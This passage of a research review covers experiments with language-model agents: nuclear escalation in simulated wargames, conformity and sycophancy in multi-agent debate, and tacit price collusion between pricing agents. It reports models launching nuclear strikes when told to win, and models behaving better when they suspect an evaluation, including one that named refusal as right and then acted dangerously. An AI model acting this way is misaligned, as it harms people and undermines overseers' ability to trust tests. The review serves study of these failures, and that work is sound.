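That figure is far lower than the 95% in Payne's tournament partly because it counts decisions, while Payne's counts games that reached the level of tactical nuclear use. Payne's games contained about 31 decisions each. If agents used nuclear weapons in 1.9% of decisions, regardless of what had happened before, 45% of such games would still include at least one use (1 − 0.981^31). A longer game gives agents more chances to escalate, even if they never react to each other.

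Jensen and colleagues also tested the effect of wording by comparing a plain version of each escalation scenario with two others, which added that the state's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike, either strategic or tactical, was a possible response. According to Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), the added sentences changed how often models chose a nuclear option by roughly 8 percentage points at most, and the change was statistically significant for only three of the eight models. The name of the country had a larger effect. Models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States.

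The small effect of framing doesn't refute League and Dawson, because describing a threat to a state's survival is different from telling its leader to win. The effect of the country's name fits the training-text explanation fairly well, since the scenarios were otherwise identical and the models must have drawn on what they had learned about each state. Jensen and colleagues point out that this difference isn't necessarily a bias, because states in different positions may have good reasons to act differently.

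*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tests a much more extreme situation. Two invented nations, Alpha and Beta, compete for a resource, and only Alpha has nuclear weapons. Touchent scripted the first nine rounds, which end with Alpha arming its weapons, and the model chooses Alpha's move in the tenth and last round. A launch destroys Beta and wins the game, and Beta can't retaliate. The prompt doesn't mention civilians or ethics, and it tells the model that its leadership "expects you to WIN".

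Touchent varied the language of the prompt and how much of the resource each side held, with 30 runs per condition. The table gives the launch rates for five of the nine models, first in English and then in Japanese.

| Model | Alpha is losing badly | The sides are level | Alpha is winning easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90%, 43% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97%, 90% | 93%, 17% | 40%, 0% |
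| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10%, 0% | 33%, 0% | 7%, 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 53%, 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 93% | 100%, 97% |

The share of escalation that comes from the game depends on which model is playing. In English, when the sides were level, GPT-5.2 always launched and Opus never did. But for some models, the position matters just as much as the choice of model. Opus's launch rate rose from 0% to 90% when Alpha was losing, while GPT-5.2's stayed at 100%.

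GPT-5.2 also shows how much the choice of game can matter for one model. It launched in at least 93% of runs in every condition of Touchent's test, yet no model in the benchmark threatened or used nuclear weapons in more than 23% of its answers. In Payne's tournament, GPT-5.2 held back until there was a deadline. Touchent's scenario combines a final round, an instruction to win and a defenceless enemy, so it's hard to say which of them led to the high launch rate.

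The effect of Japanese seems to come from the language the model reasons in. Touchent tested this by telling Sonnet which language to reason in, in the scenario where Alpha was winning easily. With an English prompt, the launch rate was 93% when the model reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons carries stronger associations with their victims, which would mean that models can learn restraint as well as coercion from training text. However, the one-sentence instruction to reason in English had itself raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%, about as large an effect as the change of language.

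None of these launches can be the result of two agents provoking each other in turn, because there was no live opponent. Some models will therefore strike without that feedback loop, but the launches don't show that a model would have reached that position by itself, since Touchent's script had already armed Alpha's weapons. The script also included nine rounds of moves by Beta, which could provoke the model even though Beta never responded to it. Every model also received the same instruction to win, so we can't separate the model's disposition from the effect of the prompt.

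### People in the same simulations

If people escalate in the same game, the game is probably part of the reason. An early study compared language models with 107 national security experts in a 2024 wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed to a considerable extent overall, but Jensen and colleagues note that the models' responses could be more aggressive and shifted with changes to the scenario. By contrast, describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

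*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six newer models with groups of students in four simulations. Three were geopolitical, about the Middle East, Taiwan and the Arctic, and the fourth was about a wildfire in the United States. Each group of students played one country or organisation and chose economic, security and political actions from menus. The models received the same briefings and menus.

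The models chose the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time in the first round, and between 16% and 33% of the time in the second, which the wildfire simulation didn't have. But both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round. This suggests that the course of the simulation pushed both groups towards harsher measures, though the second set of menus may also have offered harsher options.

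The comparison has a weak human baseline, since a single group of students played each role. Another group might have differed from the first as often as the models did. The comparison is also some evidence against the idea that models escalate because they repeat the language of coercion, since the models mostly justified their choices in terms of stability, cooperation and reducing risk, even as the choices became more severe.

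### How an umpire can create a crisis

Many wargames have an umpire who decides what each move achieves. *Shall We Play a Game? Language Models for Open-ended Wargames* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) sorts games by how freely the players can invent moves and how freely the umpire can decide the results. Payne's tournament and the eight-nation experiment both gave players a menu of moves, but Payne's used fixed rules to decide the results, while the eight-nation experiment used a language model that described them in its own words.

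An umpire with that freedom can cause escalation that neither player chose. Suppose Blue moves air defences closer to the border. If the umpire tells Red that Blue is massing forces, Red may prepare for an attack, and Blue will read about those preparations in its next prompt. Both players may have wanted only to defend themselves. Their actions would look like mutual provocation, although the umpire's wording started the escalation.

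Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, measured how much an AI umpire's rulings vary when everything else stays the same. Epstein took 378 actions from nine games with scripted players and fixed the dice rolls in advance. The umpire only decided how high a roll each action needed to succeed. When the umpire set this number freely, 14% to 16% of the outcomes changed when it judged the same actions again, compared with 3% to 6% when it could only adjust a number from the rulebook.

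These differences add up over a game. If each ruling has a 15% chance of differing between two runs, independently of the others, two runs with the same ten moves have about a 20% chance of producing the same ten outcomes. If each ruling has a 5% chance of differing, that rises to about 60%. With live players, each changed outcome would also affect what they did next.

Variation of this kind doesn't necessarily favour escalation. A panel of four AI umpires changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes changed by only 8 because most of the changes cancelled out. Epstein's exercise was about the aftermath of a security incident and didn't measure whether umpires make events more violent. To find out, an experimenter could resolve the same crisis moves with an AI umpire and with a fixed set of rules, then compare how hostile the results were.

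Some organisers already limit the language model's role as umpire. In an exercise described by War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, faculty used a model to help judge students' plans but decided the outcome of large battles themselves.

### Does it matter if the model knows it's a game?

A model might launch nuclear weapons in a wargame because it treats the launch as a move that kills nobody. In Touchent's study, several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine models took part when the same decision was presented as a move in a board game. Calling something a game can change what a model will do, although Touchent doesn't report how often the models refused.

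*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) distinguishes two ways that a model's awareness of a test might distort the results. The test may overestimate how badly the model would behave in reality if the model thinks its surroundings are simulated, but underestimate it if the model realises that someone is testing its values and behaves better than usual. Both could happen at once in a wargame.

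Evidence from other kinds of simulation is mixed. In *HarvestBench* (2026), models deliver crops in a farming game and can run over animals on the way. Models that called the task a game or simulation weren't consistently more or less likely to kill animals. But when the experimenters told Claude Sonnet that it was being evaluated, the share of animals it killed fell from 19% to 10%. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models on dangerous tasks such as controlling a robot, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the other episodes. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, since some tasks could both look more like tests and be easier to refuse. One model wrote that the right answer might be to refuse, then took the dangerous action.

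For nuclear crises, a direct test would give models the same decision described as a board game, a training exercise or advice to a real government. The test would need to count refusals separately, because leaving them out would make the results look more aggressive.

### Varying goals, menus and models

League and Dawson's border crisis and the Arctic wargame support the view that goals drive escalation. Opus and GPT-5.2 behaved differently in the same position, which suggests that the choice of model also matters, and the effects of Japanese and of a country's name suggest that training text contributes. Severity rose among both students and models, which suggests that the game itself plays a part. No experiment here compared a menu of moves with free-form moves in the same crisis, so these findings don't show what effect a menu has.

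League and Dawson propose to fill this gap with a few hundred games. They would use one scenario and one fixed version of a model, and vary whether the players have set goals and whether they choose from a menu. If set goals drive the escalation, nuclear use should be higher with them, whether or not players choose from a menu. If the menu drives it, nuclear use should be higher with a menu, even when players set their own agendas. If neither has much effect and nuclear use stays common, the model becomes the more likely cause. The umpire would have to follow the same rules throughout, because free-form moves otherwise tend to give the umpire more freedom too.

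Changing only one factor at a time from a single starting point could miss an effect that depends on a combination, such as a goal that leads to nuclear use only when the menu lists nuclear weapons. Testing all four combinations avoids this. With 50 games in each, the difference between two combinations would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, small enough to detect a change as large as the one League and Dawson saw. Repeating the experiment with other models would then show whether the result holds beyond the first one, which even a thousand more games with the same model couldn't show.

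The same approach could separate each player's contribution. League and Dawson gave only Red a goal. A follow-up could give it to Red, Blue, both or neither, and record each side's actions separately. If Blue escalates more when only Red has the goal than when neither side does, Blue is reacting to Red's behaviour or to the umpire's account of it. Replacing the umpire with fixed rules would show which.

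## Why do agents in a debate give up correct answers?

Agents that start a debate with the right answer often end with a wrong one after reading the other agents' responses. This happens even though they should share the goal of answering correctly and, unlike the governments in a simulated crisis, pose no threat to each other.

Some of these changes are conformity, which means changing an answer just because other agents gave a different one. An agent might also change its answer because it read a good argument, which debate is meant to encourage, or by chance, as it might have if asked the same question again. Counting changed answers is therefore a poor way to measure conformity.

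### How a debate works

Most experiments follow a protocol that Du and colleagues introduced in 2023:

1. Each agent answers the question independently and explains its reasoning.
2. Each agent receives the other agents' answers and explanations.
3. Each agent gives a revised answer. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The most common final answer becomes the group's answer.

Du and colleagues expected debate to raise accuracy because agents could find mistakes in each other's reasoning, and their early results on arithmetic and other problems supported this. Some proposals for supervising AI systems use a different kind of debate, in which two agents argue opposite sides in front of a judge.

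Voting can improve accuracy even if the agents never communicate, because when one agent makes a mistake, the others often outvote it. To isolate the effect of debate, experimenters have to compare the final vote with a vote on the first answers, or with agents that revised their answers alone. Pairs are harder to score than larger groups because a vote between two agents can't settle a disagreement.

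### Accuracy before and after debate

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) put groups of three agents through two rounds of debate. They tried ten combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the weakest of the three models. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, all ten groups voted less accurately after the debate than before, by 0.8 to 8 percentage points. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, seven groups lost accuracy. The worst result was a fall from 40% to 28%, in a group of one Llama agent and two Mistral agents. Results were better on school mathematics, where six groups gained accuracy. Many of the smaller changes are within the margin of error.

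Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues see this as a sign of social influence. But if the other two agents are usually right, an agent that disagrees with both is probably wrong, so switching can be sensible even if it sometimes means giving up a right answer.

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) tested pairs as well as groups of three in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*. Their agents ran on Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B and debated for five rounds. In some debates a third agent, running on Qwen, acted as judge and picked one of the debaters' answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For the mixed pair, the single-agent figure is for the better of the two models.

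| Test | Pair | Single agent | Pair | Pair with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Qwen and Qwen | 85.5 | 83.6 | 86.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | Llama and Llama | 85.0 | 83.7 | 85.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | Qwen and Llama | 85.5 | 81.0 | 86.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen and Qwen | 66.5 | 66.6 | 71.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama and Llama | 62.9 | 62.0 | 65.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen and Llama | 66.5 | 65.8 | 72.3 |

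Without a judge, five of the six pairs were less accurate than a single agent. On CommonsenseQA, the mixed pair scored 81%, although either model alone scored at least 85%. If the two models' effects on accuracy were additive, the mixed pair would score 83.7%, halfway between the two self-play pairs. Its actual score was 2.7 points lower, which suggests that mixing the models itself reduced accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, the mixed pair scored 1.5 points above the halfway mark, a difference small enough to be chance, so mixing models doesn't always reduce accuracy.

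Yao and colleagues also looked at pairs of agents that disagreed at first, with one of them right. On CommonsenseQA, 80% to 86% of these pairs failed to agree on the right answer, compared with 55% to 63% on MMLU-Pro. Agents that always settled their disagreement by tossing a coin would fail half the time. Yao and colleagues call these failures "disagreement collapse", but the failures include pairs that never agreed on any answer. Since both agents revise at the same moment, two very agreeable agents could swap answers and still disagree. When a judge had to choose one answer, the failure rate was between 36% and 46%.

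Debate also did badly in larger groups. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) compared ten debating agents with ten copies of the same model that revised their answers alone and then voted. They tested three small models on two difficult tests, MMLU-Hard and GSM-Hard, which consists of school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers. Debate was less accurate than revising alone for every model on both tests, although the two differences for Llama could be due to chance. Debate also used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens, the units of text that models read and write.

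On MMLU-Hard, a single Qwen agent instructed to check its work scored 66.7%, while ten Qwen agents debating scored 60.7%. The single agent used 619 tokens per question, compared with 17,401 for the debate. But on GSM-Hard, the single agent scored 43.5% and the ten debating agents scored 58.8%.

The largest loss in accuracy was among debating Ministral agents, which solved 20.7% of the GSM-Hard problems, compared with 48.3% for those that revised alone. This loss had little to do with agreement. In the last round, agents with a correct answer gave it up 70% of the time, yet the debaters agreed with each other less than the agents working alone did. When Bertalanič and Fortuna replaced the peers' reasoning with reasoning about unrelated problems, accuracy still fell to 31.3%, so distracting text in the prompt may account for more than half of the loss.

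### One agent against six

To measure how easily an agent gives way, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, built a benchmark called BenchForm. It has 3,299 multiple-choice questions, mostly about reasoning. A single agent answers after six scripted peers, so the peers never react to it. The benchmark has five protocols:

- **Raw:** the agent answers without peers.
- **Correct Guidance:** the peers all give the right answer.
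- **Wrong Guidance:** the peers all give a wrong answer.
- **Trust:** the peers are right in earlier rounds and wrong in the last one.
- **Doubt:** the peers are wrong in earlier rounds and right in the last one.

The conformity rate for a misleading protocol is the share of questions the agent answered correctly in Raw but got wrong under that protocol. The independence rate is the share of the questions it answered correctly in Raw that it also gets right under both Trust and Doubt.

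Across the largest models from five series, the average conformity rate was 23.5% under Wrong Guidance and 31.3% under Trust. GPT-4o gave up 24.4% of its right answers under Wrong Guidance and 37.9% under Trust. Llama 3.1-405B gave up fewer, at 10% and 15.3%. Peers with a longer good record were more persuasive. When Weng and colleagues raised the number of earlier rounds from one to five, Llama3-70B's rate under Trust rose from 33.9% to 44.4%.

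Doubt had the highest average rate, 47.2%, but this rate doesn't measure conformity in the ordinary sense. The peers give the right answer in the last round after being wrong in earlier ones, so an agent that gets it wrong is disagreeing with all six of them, possibly because it has learned to distrust them. The independence rate therefore combines resistance to wrong peers with willingness to believe peers who used to be wrong.

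Agents' own accounts don't help much in explaining why they change their answers. Weng and colleagues asked agents about cases in which they had followed others. Llama3-70B reported being influenced in 160 of 254 cases, but Qwen2-72B in only 7 of 260.

BenchForm's conformity rate also can't separate peer influence from chance, because it counts every right answer that becomes wrong, including answers that would have changed if the agent had answered again without peers.

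### How much of the change is influence?

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, added the missing control. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 exam questions from MMLU-Pro and disagreed on about a fifth of them. For 1,040 of those questions, each agent then revised its first answer in three separate conditions:

- alone, with no information about its peers
- after seeing only the peers' answers
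- after seeing the peers' answers and their reasoning

The agents changed 37% of their answers when alone, 46.9% after seeing their peers' answers, and 50.6% after seeing their peers' answers and reasoning. So most of the changes in a debate like this might have happened without any debate.

Hao and colleagues count a change as strict conformity if the agent kept its answer when alone but switched to a peer's answer after seeing the peers' answers without their reasoning. This happened in 960 of the 5,200 cases, or 18%. Of all the changes agents made after seeing only the peers' answers, 39% were strict conformity, while 55% came from agents that had also changed their answer when alone. Another 487 agents kept their answer at that stage but switched after reading the peers' reasoning. These changes don't count as conformity because new reasons may have persuaded the agents.

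Some of the 960 switches probably still happened by chance. Each agent revised alone only once, and one that kept its answer might have changed it on a second attempt. On another set of difficult questions, GPT-4o gave different answers to identical requests 22% of the time. The wording of the request also affects how often a model changes its answer. GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when Hao and colleagues asked it to answer again and 16.7% when they asked it to reconsider.

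The shares also depend heavily on the model. When alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 48% when it could see what its peers had said, so peers can make an unstable agent more stable.

Conformity also helped about as often as it hurt. Of the 960 switches, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, 349 did the reverse and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. If all these agents had kept their first answers, there would have been 54 fewer right answers. Blocking peer influence therefore wouldn't raise accuracy by itself, because agents would also keep the mistakes that their peers would have corrected.

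The gains for individual agents also did not improve the group's decision. On the disputed questions, individual accuracy was 42.2% when agents revised alone and 45.9% when they saw their peers' reasoning. Across all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time in both conditions. Compared with revising alone, debate corrected the vote on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107.

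Other results suggest that debate can lower accuracy even when agents keep their correct answers. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment, Qwen2.5-7B agents gave up 6.9% of their correct GSM-Hard answers in the last round of a debate and 6.2% when revising alone, so peers made little difference. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, no debater gave up a correct answer, yet debate was still less accurate than revising alone (58.6% against 63%). At least one agent had the correct answer on 60% of the problems after debate, compared with 70% when the agents worked alone. Early agreement may have stopped the debaters from finding some correct answers.

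Bertalanič and Fortuna report that 95.4% of the larger model's agents adopted the most common peer answer, which they describe as sycophancy, or excessive agreement. None of the model's agents gave up a correct answer, so the figure must include some that already held the popular answer, which makes it a better measure of agreement than of influence.

### One peer with a wrong answer

Hao and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to a debate between two agents. They told an agent that its earlier answer was correct, then showed it a wrong answer from a single scripted peer. The table shows how often the agent adopted the wrong answer.

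| What the peer provided | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the wrong answer | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| The answer and a claim that it was correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| The answer and general text that solved nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| The answer and plausible false reasoning | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The first row is the closest to pure conformity, because the peer gave no reasons. In a similar run without a peer, GPT-4o reached the same wrong answer only 8.2% of the time, so chance explains little of its 64.4%. False reasoning was the most persuasive for all three models. General text made GPT-4o more likely to give up its answer and DeepSeek less likely.

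These rates are much higher than we should expect in ordinary debates. Hao and colleagues picked 500 cases from questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead. In nearly half of them, the agent had not originally given the correct answer that they attributed to it.

### Why talking may change nothing on average

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debates between five agents with a vote on their first answers. Across seven tests, Qwen2.5-7B agents averaged 76.9% accuracy with a vote, 73.8% after two rounds of debate and 70.5% after five. The whole gap after two rounds came from the arithmetic test, and the vote and the debate were about equally accurate on the other six. Llama-3.1-8B agents averaged 72.4% with a vote and 69.3% after two rounds.

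To explain why debate adds so little, Choi and colleagues use a model that works like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. An agent answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back. After each round, it adds one ball for every answer it saw, including its own. Suppose the urn holds S balls and a share p of them stand for the right answer. If the agent sees n answers and c of them are right, its new share is

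p′ = (pS + c)/(S + n)

If the agents it sees, itself included, have the same average chance p of being right, the expected value of c is np. The expected new share is then

E[p′] = (pS + np)/(S + n) = p

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. A single debate can raise or lower the agent's chance of being right, but on average the agent is no more likely to be right than before.

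For example, suppose two agents each start with an urn holding three balls for the right answer and two for the wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. There is a 36% chance that both are right, which raises the share of balls for the right answer in each urn to 5/7. There is a 48% chance that they disagree, which makes the share 4/7, and a 16% chance that both are wrong, which makes it 3/7. The average share is then 0.36 × 5/7 + 0.48 × 4/7 + 0.16 × 3/7 = 0.6, the same as at the start.

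Debate can still make a majority vote less accurate in this model, because agents that have seen the same answers tend to make the same mistakes. The majority of five independent agents with these urns would be right 68.3% of the time. After one round of debate, each agent would still be right 60% of the time on average, but the majority would be right only 66.7% of the time.

The proof assumes that the answers an agent sees are as accurate on average as its own. This assumption fails for a strong agent with a weak partner. If one agent starts at 80% accuracy and the other at 40%, with five balls each, one exchange moves them to about 74% and 46% on average. The strong agent gives up correct answers even though the pair's average stays at 60%.

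The urn model also assumes that right answers are no more persuasive than wrong ones, but Hao and colleagues' results suggest they are somewhat more persuasive, which would make debate slightly helpful. Among agents with equal support from their peers, those that were wrong switched to an available right answer 33% of the time, while those that were right switched to a wrong answer 24% of the time.

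Choi and colleagues found that the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat over the rounds, as the model predicts. But the arithmetic results with Qwen are hard to reconcile with this. A single agent was right 81% of the time, while the vote of five agents after three rounds was right only 67% of the time. At most two of the five can be right when the vote is wrong, so even if every correct vote was unanimous, the agents' average accuracy after debate was at most 80%, and probably well below that. Debate seems to have made the individual agents less accurate on this test.

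### How a small bias can take over

In the urn model, a debate is as likely to help as to hurt. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, describes how a group can instead move predictably towards a bias that its members share. Okawa adapts a model that physicists developed to explain how the atoms in a magnet line up. For a choice between two options, let m be the group's average opinion, from −1 if everyone picks one option to +1 if everyone picks the other. The average in the next round is roughly

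m′ = tanh[(λzm + h)/T]

Here λ measures how strongly each agent conforms, z is the number of other agents it sees, h is the bias all the agents share, and T is the randomness of their choices. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between −1 and +1.

Without the bias, a small majority grows or shrinks by a factor of about λz/T each round. If the factor is 0.5, a lean of 0.1 (a 55 to 45 split) falls to about 0.05 and then 0.025. If the factor is 2, the same lean grows to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and then 0.94, when 97% of the agents agree. When λz/T is greater than about 1, conformity outweighs randomness and the group locks in, with a small shared bias deciding which way it goes.

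Okawa varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, in groups of agents. Ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents chose investments, and six GPT-3.5 agents judged answers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. At low temperatures, the investors concentrated on American stocks and the judges came to favour GPT-3.5's answers, usually within a round or two. Higher temperatures weakened both biases.

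But low temperature would produce agreement even without conformity. If λ is zero, the formula becomes tanh(h/T), which approaches 1 as T falls, because identical agents with little randomness all make the same choice. The growth of the bias from round to round is better evidence of influence, but agents revising alone might also drift towards their bias. Okawa's estimates of λ on a gender-bias task were highest for DeepSeek and below zero for GPT models, which suggests that the GPT agents leaned slightly away from their peers. Any agreement among them would then come more from shared bias than from conformity.

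Hao and colleagues found some evidence for tipping in larger groups. They took 250 agents that had started with a wrong answer and varied how many of their four peers gave the right one. The agents' accuracy was 5.6% with no correct peer, 14% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. The urn model predicts that each additional correct peer raises accuracy by the same amount, but the second raised it by far the most.

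In a pair of agents, agreement becomes steadily more stable as conformity increases, with no such tipping point at λ/T = 1. Under Okawa's rule, an unbiased agent repeats its partner's last answer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2λ/T)). If the two agents agree, the chance that both repeat their answer is 53% when λ/T is 0.5, 78% when it is 1 and 96% when it is 2.

### Agreeable and contrary partners

If agents give up correct answers because they conform, contrary agents might help. Yao and colleagues wrote eight prompts, ranging from a "troublemaker" prompt that tells an agent to reason independently and be willing to disagree, to a "peacemaker" prompt that tells it to put harmony above accuracy. They tested every combination of these prompts in pairs of agents.

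Two Qwen agents scored between 82% and 83.9% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 83.6% without these prompts. They did worst when both were peacemakers. A Qwen agent paired with a Llama agent scored between 79% and 82.1%, compared with 81% without the prompts, and did best when both were troublemakers. Even then, the pair was less accurate than either model alone. The gains may be partly luck, since they come from picking the best of dozens of combinations.

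Yao and colleagues recommend mixing peacemakers and troublemakers, because many of their best groups had both. The Qwen and Llama pair is an exception, so the safer conclusion is to avoid pairing two very agreeable agents.

How often agents abandoned right answers also correlated strongly (0.90) with how sycophantic another model judged them to be. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judging model had to look for agents that changed their answers to match others, and in a pair, an agent that abandons a right answer usually adopts its partner's wrong one.

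### Which remedies work?

Telling agents to think for themselves has mixed results. Weng and colleagues gave agents a more independent persona, which raised the independence rate from 28.6% to 40% for Llama3-70B and from 57.6% to 68.6% for Qwen2-72B. They also asked agents to double-check their answers, which roughly halved Llama3-70B's conformity rate under Trust, from 44.4% to 22.8%, but raised Qwen2-72B's from 30.5% to 45%. Wynn and colleagues told agents they would earn a payoff for correct answers, but this didn't significantly reduce the number of right answers they abandoned.

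Hao and colleagues predicted which fifth of the agents were most likely to adopt a peer's answer and told those agents to rely on their own judgement. In that group, harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable change in accuracy. When they instead used the true answers to find agents that were right but at risk of changing, accuracy in the riskiest group rose by 14.6 points. The difficulty is knowing which agents are right, because the true answers aren't available in a real debate.

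Diversity among agents has helped in some experiments. In Okawa's tests, groups that mixed GPT-4.1, Llama and DeepSeek showed weaker biased agreement than groups of three identical agents. Mixing agents with different temperatures also reduced bias and improved performance on the investment and judging tasks. But adding randomness doesn't always help. When Bertalanič and Fortuna raised the temperature of their Qwen agents from 0.4 to 0.7, the agents disagreed more at first but ended up agreeing almost as much as before. Debate was still no more accurate than having each agent revise its answer alone.

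Choi and colleagues improved debate by making agents conform more. In one version, an agent kept its answer whenever it matched the previous round's majority. In another, it adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. Both raised Qwen's average accuracy after two rounds from 73.3% to about 76.3%, still slightly below the 76.9% from voting without a debate. Following the majority helps here because the majority is usually right, but two agents that disagree have no majority to follow.

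Adding a judge has worked best so far in debates between two agents. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, all six pairs were more accurate than a single agent when a judge was added, by 0.2 to 5.8 percentage points. The judge's agreeableness made little difference. However, the judge is another agent with its own knowledge, so the gain may not come from the debate. Testing this would require the missing comparison with a judge that saw only the two agents' first answers.

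## How do two pricing agents come to charge high prices without communicating?

Two sellers can keep their prices high without communicating if each expects the other to respond to a price cut with its own. Economists call this tacit collusion. Pricing agents built on language models often reach high prices in simulated markets, but expected retaliation may not be the reason, because a seller that is bad at choosing prices can also charge too much.

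Most of the experiments simulate the same market, a Bertrand duopoly, in which two sellers repeatedly set prices at the same time and then see the results. Later researchers copied the version in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020).

### What a seller gains by undercutting

The two products are similar but not identical, so a seller that charges a little more than its rival loses some customers but not all of them. The share of customers who buy from seller 1 follows the logit formula:

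q₁ = e^((a − p₁)/μ) / [e^((a − p₁)/μ) + e^((a − p₂)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the prices, a is the quality of both products, a₀ is the appeal of buying nothing, and μ measures how different the products are. Seller 1 earns (p₁ − c)q₁, where c is the cost of one unit. In the standard version a = 2, a₀ = 0, c = 1 and μ = 0.25.

The competitive benchmark is the Nash price, at which neither seller can gain by changing its own price alone. With logit demand, a seller does best when its markup, p − c, equals μ/(1 − q). Both sellers satisfy this condition at a price of 1.473, where each serves 47.1% of customers and the markup is 0.25/(1 − 0.471) = 0.473.

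A single owner of both products would charge more, because cutting the price of one would draw some customers away from the other. Its best markup is μ/(1 − 2q), which gives a joint-monopoly price of 1.925. At that price e^((2 − 1.925)/0.25) = e^0.3 = 1.35, so each product sells to 1.35/(1.35 + 1.35 + 1) = 36.5% of customers and earns 0.925 × 0.365, or about 0.34. The share of customers who buy nothing rises from 6% at the Nash price to 27%.

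Two separate sellers can earn the same amount by both charging 1.925, but each could then earn more by undercutting the other. If seller 2 stays at 1.925, seller 1 earns the most by charging 1.662.

| Situation | Prices (1, 2) | Seller 1's share | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the Nash price | 1.473, 1.473 | 47.1% | 0.2229 | 0.2229 |
| Both charge the joint-monopoly price | 1.925, 1.925 | 36.5% | 0.3375 | 0.3375 |
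| Seller 1 undercuts | 1.662, 1.925 | 62.2% | 0.4117 | 0.2008 |

Suppose that after any undercut both sellers charge the Nash price forever. The discount factor, δ, is how much a seller values profit in the next round compared with the same profit now. Keeping the price high is worth 0.3375/(1 − δ), and undercutting is worth 0.4117 + 0.2229δ/(1 − δ). Keeping it high is better if

δ > (0.4117 − 0.3375)/(0.4117 − 0.2229) = 0.0742/0.1888 = 0.39

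A much milder punishment can also work. One round at the Nash price costs the seller that undercut 0.3375 − 0.2229 = 0.1146, which is enough to deter it if δ is above 0.65. Calvano and colleagues set δ at 0.95, so their sellers had good reason to avoid even a short price war. But this only proves that high prices can last. Two sellers that charge the Nash price forever also have no reason to change, and the calculation doesn't determine which outcome they will reach.

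Researchers often summarise the outcome with a collusion index:

Δ = (average profit − Nash profit)/(joint-monopoly profit − Nash profit)

The profit index is 0 when sellers earn the Nash profit and 1 when they earn as much as a joint monopoly. A negative value means that competition has pushed profits below the Nash level, as Lee and Park (2026) note in *Faithful yet Collusive*. Some researchers calculate a similar index from prices, but it keeps rising when sellers charge more than a monopoly would, even though their profits fall. Neither index can show whether the threat of punishment is keeping prices high.

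### Learning to collude by trial and error

The sellers in Calvano and colleagues' experiment used Q-learning, an older method in which a program keeps a table of estimated profits for each price in each situation. It tries prices and updates the table based on the profits they earn. Nobody told the programs to collude, yet they settled on prices well above the Nash price and somewhat below the joint-monopoly price. When the experimenters forced one seller to cut its price for a single round, its rival cut too, and both prices then climbed back. Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as a punishment the programs had learned.

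The learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds. At one price change an hour, 100,000 rounds would take more than 11 years, so it was unclear whether real sellers would ever run enough rounds. Newer learning algorithms are faster. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) reports collusive outcomes within 50,000 rounds, although punishment made one-round price cuts unprofitable in only 36% of simulations.

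### Two GPT-4 sellers

Language models can play from the first round without this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two language model agents in the same market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds, along with its own sales and profits. It wasn't given the demand formula or told that its competitor was an AI. The agents could affect each other only through their prices.

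Each agent also wrote down its plans and insights, which went into its next prompt. In a separate test with one seller and no competitor, GPT-4 found the best price in all 12 runs with these notes and in only 6 of 12 without them.

Fish and colleagues told every agent that its top priority was to maximise profit in the long run. They then added one of two instructions, and ran 21 games with each:

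- The profit prompt told the agent to explore different strategies but not to "take actions which undermine profitability".
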